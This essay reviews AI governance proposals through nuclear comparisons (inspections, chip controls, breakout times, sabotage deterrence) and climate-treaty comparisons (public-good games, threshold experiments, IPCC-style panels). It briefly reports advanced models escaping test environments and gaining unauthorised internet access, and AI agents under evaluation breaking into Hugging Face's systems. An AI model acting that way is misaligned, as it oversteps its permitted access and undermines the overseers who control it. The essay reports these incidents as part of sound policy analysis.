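Writers on domestic regulation are fairly optimistic. Some want AI developers to show, as nuclear operators do, that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance. Others recommend systems for reporting accidents and near misses, or study nuclear liability law. That law often makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits what it has to pay and requires it to carry insurance. Their optimism seems reasonable, because a government can regulate companies on its own territory without a rival's consent. It can do much less about developers abroad, which makes the other proposals harder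 to carry out.

Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where AI is unlike nuclear technology. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely, and helps them identify policies that are unlikely to work. It also makes radical ideas for AI easier to discuss, because serious people once considered an equally radical one, handing nuclear weapons to an international body. Researchers can learn from the differences too, since working out why uranium inspections would fail for software shows them what an AI treaty would need instead.

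This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy nuclear policy. Hatz's selection rules probably favoured writers who found the comparison helpful, because she excluded those who drew no recommendations from it. People can also borrow a concept loosely, but inspections work only if there is something to inspect.

### Inspectors for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material, and the agency's inspectors visit their plants to verify the declarations. Accascina (2026) points out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that countries without a nuclear industry also benefit, because they get an assurance that none of them could have obtained alone.

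Altman proposed a similar AI body in 2023 with two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. At least ten of the works in Hatz's review discuss the IAEA as a model. CIA director John Ratcliffe has also made the comparison, according to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"), a Romanian summary of an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation already inspect leading AI models, testing them before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina asks why only two countries should have this assurance. In 2026 an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, and two weeks later the Commerce Department let about a hundred American institutions use it. The White House made both decisions, and European officials complained about depending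 on Washington.

Other countries might want an AI inspectorate, but they would need the United States and China, which have the most to hide, to grant its inspectors access by treaty. The IAEA's inspectors can enter a plant because its government has agreed by treaty to let them in, whereas a company that volunteers its models for testing can stop whenever it likes.

Critics cited in Hatz's review also point to the IAEA's weak enforcement. The agency can report violations but cannot force a government to comply. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. The critics add that AI changes faster than international bodies can respond, that private companies build most of it, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

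Private ownership seems the least serious of these objections, since the IAEA already inspects nuclear plants run by private companies. Disagreement about the danger is more serious. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that advanced models escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Digi24 reports that the disclosures alarmed Washington, but that such incidents are unlikely to produce lasting political pressure by themselves because they have not yet caused large-scale damage.

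Many of the writers whom Hatz reviews would therefore combine some of the IAEA's functions with those of other bodies, such as the organisation that sets standards for civil aviation, rather than copy the IAEA whole. But combining institutions wouldn't solve the hardest problem, which is deciding what an AI inspector should count. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

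### Chips in the place of uranium

In 2024 Girish Sastry and colleagues proposed that governments focus on chips. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, but only the chips that supply compute are physical objects, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Hatz explains that Sastry and colleagues compare chips to the enriched uranium needed for a bomb. A government might still know where the large collections of chips are even if it cannot inspect every program.

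*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the same comparison. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The paper recommends that governments record shipments and keep inventories of advanced chips, and require features that reveal a chip's location, mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

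Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the comparison. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium. A leak of a model's weights could also undermine the controls, a danger with no close nuclear parallel.

Governments would also need a reason to accept the controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave most governments a reason to accept nuclear controls. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had the bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

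Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

Cullen O'Keefe adapted the bargain in 2024 as "Chips for Peace", named after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members. Also in 2024, Emery-Xu and co-authors proposed an "NPT+", which would allow only limited proliferation of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share the benefits.

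Both plans would favour a club of advanced countries, as people also complain the nuclear treaty does. Staying outside the club, or joining on poor terms, would probably do a country more harm with AI than with nuclear technology. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power stations, and most countries never wanted the weapons. A country without advanced chips could fall behind in almost every industry. Its government would want a generous share of the benefits and a promise that the club would keep delivering them. Otherwise it would have good reason to smuggle chips or learn to make them.

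### How long a cheat would need

If AI agreements are to control chips the way nuclear agreements control uranium, inspectors need to find hidden chips before the breakout time runs out.

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of 10^27 operations (single calculations) or more, and a country hides 10,000 chips from the inspectors. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. Because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, they average only 40% of that. Together they perform

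10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

A run of 10^27 operations therefore takes 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 7.9 years, which gives the inspectors plenty of time.

But researchers keep finding algorithms that get the same results from less compute. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the same hidden chips become dangerous much sooner.

| When the run starts | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 10,000 hidden chips |
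|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^27 | 7.9 years |
| In 1 year | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| In 2 years | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10.5 months |
| In 3 years | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 months |
| In 4 years | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 weeks |

A country that started training now would finish in 7.9 years. If it left the chips idle for two years first, it would finish in less than three. A country planning to cheat would therefore wait, and while it waited, inspectors could find its stored chips but no illegal training run.

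Inspectors who want a year's warning can miss about 79,000 chips today, but only 8,800 in two years and fewer than 1,000 in four. The treaty's limit would also have to fall by two-thirds a year, or anyone could reach the forbidden capability with a legal training run.

Unlike this requirement, the amount of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen by two-thirds every year. Engineers have built better centrifuges, just as they have built better chips, and improved bomb designs need somewhat less material, but a uranium bomb still needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

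The result depends on the assumed rate of progress. If the treaty slowed research enough that the required compute fell only by half in two years, the hidden chips would still take about four years.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two rival countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Their compute keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats late in the pause has more compute to cheat with.

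If a follower six months behind the leader cheats on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. It takes longer than six months because the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. If it cheats two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months, though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

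Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time, and 1.0 if both race. Both also race if inspectors catch a cheat in time. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* on average. This is no better than 2.5 once *p* reaches about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss two cheats out of three.

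But they have to achieve that 32% in less and less time, so monitoring becomes more expensive. No country will pay more than 1.5 for it, because that is how much more it gains from keeping the agreement than from racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
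| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on the countries would rather race than pay. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year American-Chinese pause.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that a follower gains something decisive as soon as it passes the paused leader. In his main example, the leader would restart after three years and still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. If all that mattered was building that AI first, the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

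Even if the numbers change, a treaty's inspections should still have to improve during its lifetime just to remain as effective. Breakout time falls in Gan's calculation because the stock of chips grows, whereas in the earlier example it falls because algorithms improve. Governments that froze chip production would stop only the first decline. If they stopped neither, breakout time would fall faster than either calculation suggests.

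Gan also finds that agreements are harder between equals. A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement could not start at the basic cost of monitoring. This complicates the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues take from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because equal strength may make rivals more willing to bargain over AI but leave each of them less time to detect the other's cheating.

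### Whether inspectors could verify a limit

In 2023, Mauricio Baker studied the successes and failures of nuclear verification and concluded that AI might be manageable. According to Hatz, Baker thinks governments could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level they have already handled with nuclear weapons if they focus on things inspectors can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Baker also stresses quick detection and rules that governments can update as the technology changes.

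Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, are more sceptical in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that nuclear verification works because experts can make physical measurements and compare them with an objective standard. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart.

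Inspectors can use neutron detectors to find nuclear material, but nobody has a comparable instrument for dangerous software. Researchers are trying to infer what a model has learned and how it will behave from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Baker and the sceptics are mostly discussing different kinds of agreement. An inspector can check how many chips a data centre has, and perhaps whether they have been used to train a very large model, without understanding the model. That might be enough to enforce a limit on training runs, but not a ban on uses such as selecting military targets, because the same chips can run permitted and forbidden programs. The sceptics have the better case on agreements about what AI does rather than how much compute goes into it.

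Even for a limit on compute, Baker's case is stronger today than it may be in a few years. Inspectors can now look for a handful of enormous data centres, but the earlier example suggests that they would eventually have to look for a thousand chips in a warehouse. His conditions about preparing early and updating the rules are essential, because the sites an inspectorate was designed to inspect might no longer matter if it took ten years to set up.

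Inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to steal secrets or choose targets, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems inspect instead. These would examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether it complied with the agreement. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would also still have to verify software, because they would need to know that the inspecting system itself could be trusted.

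### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that cannot verify an agreement might rely on threats instead. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough protected weapons to destroy the other even after being attacked. This condition, *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), gave neither a reason to start a nuclear war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). If one country tries to build a superintelligence and dominate the world, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, because they would be in danger whether the country controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it. The threat of sabotage should deter countries from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to spy on and hard to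 defend. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

A rival would start with spying. It might then secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights, launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To contain the conflict, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, open them to some inspection, and agree not to fortify them. They compare the last measure to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to attack by the other.

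Despite its name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a poor match for nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that the case for MAIM depends on the features of AI, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

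Campaigns against other countries' nuclear programmes are a closer analogy, but a less encouraging one. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States had also let the Soviet Union get one in 1949. Great powers have thus twice let a rival acquire the most powerful weapon in existence, which counts against the claim that they would automatically stop a superintelligence. The stakes might be higher with superintelligence, but leaders would have to believe that early enough to act.

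A nuclear attack crosses a visible threshold, since the launch of a hundred missiles is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI has no such threshold, because a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a threshold, an "intelligence recursion" in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers. MIRI replies that this threshold may come too late, because such a system might improve too quickly for anyone to react. The recursion may also arrive gradually, as AI takes over more of the researchers' work each year. Governments could watch for it more easily with inspectors on site, but MAIM relies on threats to get inspectors admitted, and those threats aren't convincing until somebody can see what is happening.

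Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down. This is a fair point about precision, but everybody would notice a blackout, while automated research would look from outside much like a software company at work.

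**Attribution.** A country under nuclear attack needs to know whom to strike back at. Wildeford and Delaney think that AI could make attacks much harder to trace, since it could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because sabotage stops a project whoever carries it out. That is true of stopping a project, but deterrence also requires the target government to recognize the sabotage. Training runs often go wrong without sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention as useful cover for saboteurs. If developers mistake sabotage for a bug, they will fix it and carry on, and their government won't know it was warned. They might also mistake a bug for sabotage and blame a country that did nothing.

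**A credible response.** Under MAD, each side could be almost certain that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. Sabotage of an AI project is less certain to work, because developers can return to a saved copy of a model and rebuild a data centre. In war games that MIRI describes, covert sabotage by the United States and China slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them. The attacker also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

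Iskander Rehman and his co-authors at RAND argue that a country threatened with sabotage may as well continue its AI project. If it gives up, it loses the project, which is also what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded.

Suppose, for illustration, that controlling a superintelligence is worth 20 times what the project costs. A country that risks only the project should go ahead unless sabotage is more than 95% likely to work. If the saboteur would also inflict other damage worth ten times the project's cost, that threshold falls to about 63%. The threat becomes effective only when it includes punishment, which could start a war.

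Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to go ahead. Limited sabotage would show that its rivals were serious, and protecting the project would take money away from research. If the country refused all talks and fortified its data centres, everyone would know what it intended. This could plausibly slow a race, but it offers much less assurance than the name implies.

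**A stable aftermath.** Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades partly because the weapons do nothing until someone uses them, and because neither side can destroy all of the other's in a first strike, so striking first gains nothing. MAIM relies on striking first, but the victim still has its researchers and their ideas afterwards. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better chips and algorithms would probably make any such standoff temporary, just as they shorten breakout times. It also warns that the standoff could fail if even one important government did not understand that it was in one.

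Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect MAIM to last for decades. They hope it would give governments the time and motive to build a verification system. Nuclear history offers some support for this hope, since mutual fear did lead to arms control, but such agreements need constant upkeep. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

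Hendrycks and colleagues would rather keep data centres exposed, but other strategists take nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States can deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, instead of threats of preventive war.

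Both sides can cite the same history because Cold War stability depended on exposed cities and protected missiles. A data centre resembles both, since a rival would threaten it and its owner's strength comes from it. If a lead in AI brings only a modest advantage, resilience is the safer policy, because a country that can withstand its rival's progress has no need to attack. If the lead is decisive, resilience won't protect the country that comes second, and its government will be tempted by sabotage whether or not countries have agreed on rules for it.

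## Climate-change comparisons tested by treaties and experiments

People who compare AI to climate change see it as a problem that many parties cause and all of them share, unlike nuclear deterrence, which involves a few governments that can threaten each other. Power stations, farms and vehicles everywhere add greenhouse gases to the same atmosphere. No government controls the total, the harm builds up over decades, and each country would like the others to cut their emissions. If AI development is like this, the right policy is a long campaign of scientific assessment, treaties that tighten in stages, and research that makes safe technology cheaper.

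### Restraint as a public good

A *public good* is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose each of ten parties can contribute 10 to a public good, and each contribution gives 2 to every party, including the contributor. A party that contributes alone gets 2 back and loses 8. If all ten contribute, each gets 20 back and gains 10.

But a party that contributes nothing still receives 18 if the other nine contribute. Whatever the others do, each party is 8 better off if it doesn't contribute. If they all reason this way, nobody contributes and nobody gains anything, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

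For AI, contributing could mean delaying a risky model or funding safety research, either of which would make everyone slightly safer. A developer that contributes in the public-good game has to fear only that others will benefit without contributing, while one that holds back in the two-player races described earlier also has to fear what its rival will do if it wins.

A danger threshold can give parties a self-interested reason to cooperate. If everyone knows that disaster will strike unless eight parties contribute, and seven already have, the eighth can save itself by contributing. Climate negotiators have hoped that a limit such as 2°C of warming would work this way, and economists and psychologists have tested the idea in the laboratory.

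### Groups that had to reach a target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each student in several groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they hadn't paid in. Otherwise, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

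A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept the other €20. When the risk was 90%, players who paid nothing and whose group missed the target could expect to keep €4 on average. Five of the ten groups facing this risk reached the target, and the rest narrowly missed it. When the risk was 50%, players who paid nothing in a failed group could expect to keep €20, the same as a player who paid a fair share in a successful group, and one group in ten succeeded. When the risk was 10%, they could expect to keep €36, and every group failed.

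With only ten groups at each level of risk, the difference between five successes and one could be luck, though the difference between five and none probably isn't. It is more worrying that half the groups failed at 90% risk, even though the players knew the danger, could easily afford to prevent it and would have gained by doing so.

Governments dealing with AI have to estimate the risk themselves, whereas an experimenter tells players what it is. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would have little reason to contribute to prevention, even if another puts it at 90%.

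### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know where the threshold is. Groups of ten bought tokens for a common pool. Each player could buy up to ten tokens at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every token paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

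*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that 80% of groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold was 150 tokens, but none did when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hindered groups much less.

If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 tokens, an extra token within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 return, the buyer gets €0.20 for €1, so no single player has a reason to buy, even though the whole group gets €2 from each token and everyone would gain if everyone bought.

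If the range is ten tokens wide, each token lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than it costs. If the range is 20 wide, a token is worth €0.80, less than it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges in a later experiment, and the results fit this calculation well. Every group failed when the range was 20 or 30 wide, but 40% succeeded when it was ten wide.

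Hurlstone and his co-authors made the game more like real negotiations by repeating it over ten rounds. Forty groups of six people played it at an Australian university. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What players knew about the target | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| It was $120 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 42% |
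| The same, then between $84 and $156 | 38% |
| The same, then between $108 and $132 | 61% |

Uncertainty did less harm than in the single-round game. Only the precise warning seemed to help, and even that improvement could have been due to chance. Players who received that warning could have guaranteed their safety by paying $22 each. Most groups aimed for about $20 per player, which left roughly an even chance of disaster.

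Players also proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they paid, and these gaps widened with uncertainty. If governments behave similarly, vague warnings about AI may produce ambitious declarations and little restraint. Tests of AI models would help more if they showed fairly precisely which capabilities are dangerous. People currently disagree about whether there is a threshold and where it lies.

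However, a large enough potential loss could give people a reason to act despite the uncertainty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players would have had a reason to buy expensive tokens even with the widest threshold range if each had stood to lose more than €95 instead of €15. A government that thinks AI could kill everyone might limit development without knowing where the danger threshold is, while one that expects an expensive accident might not.

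These games are good at isolating the effect of one change, such as a wider range, but they cannot predict how often governments will succeed. The students knew the rules, trusted the experimenter about the danger, and had no voters or lobbyists to satisfy. Above all, no player could gain power over the others by refusing to pay.

Most of the players were also equals, unlike countries. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others in which a computer made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left the second three richer. Once everyone could choose freely, the richer players still paid much less than the poorer ones. Groups did much better if players could announce pledges, because the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor believed them. Countries behind in AI might similarly want to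 see the leaders commit first.

### Why some environmental treaties worked better

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Members first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs and later agreed to end it. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol originally covered.

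Free riding was a smaller problem for CFCs than for greenhouse gases. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. This is like a player in the ten-party game getting back far more than 10 from its own contribution. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

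The Montreal Protocol also changed the incentives of countries that cared less about ozone depletion. Members banned trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had binding targets but no comparable incentives. Industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–12, while China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was set to miss its target by a wide margin, and faced no penalty. Most of the countries that kept their targets met them, but global emissions still rose.

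The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in nearly every country by letting each set its own target. Governments must report on their progress and submit new pledges every five years, but face no penalty for missing their targets. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. That is less than most forecasts before Paris, partly because solar power and batteries have become much cheaper, but it is well above the agreement's goal.

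*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) found that a review like the one in the Paris Agreement affected players' targets and pledges more than it affected their contributions. Pledges helped in the Tavoni experiment, but those players knew exactly how much the group needed to contribute.

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a *climate club*. Its members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a small tariff on all imports from non-member countries. In his economic model, agreements without a penalty achieved very little, while a tariff of a few per cent led most regions to join.

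Suppose some parties in the ten-party game form a club, and each member imposes a penalty of 2 on every outsider without losing anything itself. An outsider facing five members would lose 10, which is more than the 8 it saves by not contributing, so it joins. The next outsider faces six members and would lose 12, so it joins too. But members would leave a club of three, because the first to leave would lose only 4 in penalties. A club therefore has to be fairly large before it can grow by itself.

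In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin argues that cooperation is easier if parties can punish a defector while still cooperating themselves. Members of the Montreal Protocol could do this by refusing to trade with the defector, but members of the Kyoto Protocol had no such option. Raising their own emissions in response to Canada's departure would have hurt everyone.

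### The same designs applied to AI

Each design suggests a different AI policy.

| Design | AI policy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Control a few inputs, such as advanced chips, refuse to sell them to non-members, and help poorer members with the costs | No company can offer a safe substitute for the most capable AI |
| Kyoto | Put binding limits on the computing power that leading countries use for training | A leading country can refuse to join or can leave |
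| Paris | Have every country and company publish safety pledges, and review them regularly | Nobody loses anything by missing a pledge |
| Climate club | Let AI companies sell in members' markets only if they accept common safety rules | Members may need the AI more than its makers need them as customers |

Governments have mostly chosen something like the Paris Agreement. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron launched in November, builds on voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the declaration's main promises. Developers would disclose known risks, give qualified independent evaluators access, and have ways to shut their models down. The signatories would also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common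 format.

The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the text had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

Two weeks later Macron suggested something closer to a club. He told a summit in Barbados that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before entering a market, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then.

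This would give the pledges some force, but how much depends on which markets take part. An American developer might accept the rules to keep its customers across Europe. If only a few small countries excluded it, their own firms would probably suffer more than the developer would.

### Scientific panels

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, four years before they signed their first climate treaty. Its authors assess published studies and do no new research. They say how confident they are in each finding and respond to comments from other scientists and governments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government can't easily disown a summary it has approved, but it can insist on softer wording before approving it. A full set of reports takes five to seven years.

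The *International AI Safety Report* follows the IPCC's method, except that governments do not approve the text. It grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 governments nominated advisers, but the writers decide what it says. They published full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

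The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members serving three-year terms, and Bengio chairs it jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. Like the IPCC, it is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but it doesn't submit its findings for government approval as the IPCC does. It leaves out military uses of AI.

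The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven areas, from economic effects to human rights, and warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to act but may be too late by the time it is clear. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* adds that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

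In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, identifies a combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety either. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

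A brief within months is a great improvement on the IPCC's timetable. The panel's caution may still slow it down. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Ressa as telling reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific support. The IPCC had time to wait for consensus because temperatures rise slowly. Its scientists could also measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, while AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own models.

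Access to that evidence could also bring experts too close to the industry. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleges that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The allegation comes from an investigation by his own newspaper, *Byline Times*, and does not show that any of the panel's findings are wrong. But because independence is the panel's main asset, it has good reason to disclose any such ties before journalists report them.

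### The case for a long campaign

In *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (Second Thoughts, 2023), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argues that people worried about AI should build institutions before they know exactly which laws they want. He points out that the public would never have accepted a law requiring clean power in 1975, when solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did in 2023. Campaigners, engineers and officials spent decades making such laws possible.

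Newman's main example is the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. It offered hundreds of billions of dollars in subsidies, and many of its provisions were well designed because expert groups had worked on climate policy for years and had earned politicians' trust. Newman wants similar groups for AI that welcome people with different worries and win small victories first, such as a rule requiring AI companies to label generated content once there is a reliable way to do it. He expects the result to be an untidy mixture of standards, subsidies and mandates, as it was for climate.

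This is sensible advice about institutions, since a government will need trained staff whatever AI policy it chooses. But the climate law had decades of preparation behind it, and Congress still cut back many of its subsidies in 2025. A commenter on Newman's essay adds that climate campaigners lost credibility when disasters they had predicted for particular years didn't happen. People who predict a date for an AI catastrophe run the same risk.

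Newman's advice about timing is less convincing. The Paris Agreement came 36 years after the first World Climate Conference in 1979. Newman thought the most serious AI risks were far enough away to leave time for preparation, though he also expected AI to move faster than climate change, perhaps much faster. He admitted that merely delaying the worst AI outcomes would not count as success, whereas preventing even a tenth of a degree of warming does some good.

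Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that climate change and AI both involve *uncertainty*, which, unlike *risk*, can't be calculated. Both are uncertain because people are altering systems that alter them in turn. Future technology is especially hard to predict, since anyone who could fully describe an invention could probably build it now.

Katzenstein distrusts precise estimates of what climate change or AI will cost. He cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who warned that models such as Nordhaus's might miss the rare catastrophes that matter most. An estimate of AI's average effect on national income could have the same flaw. This is a good reason to be modest about forecasts, but it applies to many new technologies and doesn't favour modelling AI policy on a climate treaty over, say, a nuclear one.

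He also quotes the political scientist Bentley Allan, who argues that scientists put climate change on the agenda without removing the uncertainty, by presenting it as a potentially catastrophic security threat. This can be reconciled with the threshold experiments, in which uncertainty made cooperation collapse, because getting governments to discuss a danger is easier than getting them to pay to prevent it. Uncertain warnings led governments to agree on the 2°C goal but have not kept emissions on course to meet it.

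### A private prize and sudden harm

A country that keeps developing AI while others hold back might gain power over them, whereas one that keeps burning coal while others stop saves money but gains no such power. Suppose that in the ten-party game, a party that refuses to contribute while the other nine do so also wins a prize of 30. Its gain from refusing rises from 8 to 38. If each of the nine members imposes a penalty of 2, the total of 18 is enough to deter refusal in the climate game but not in this one.

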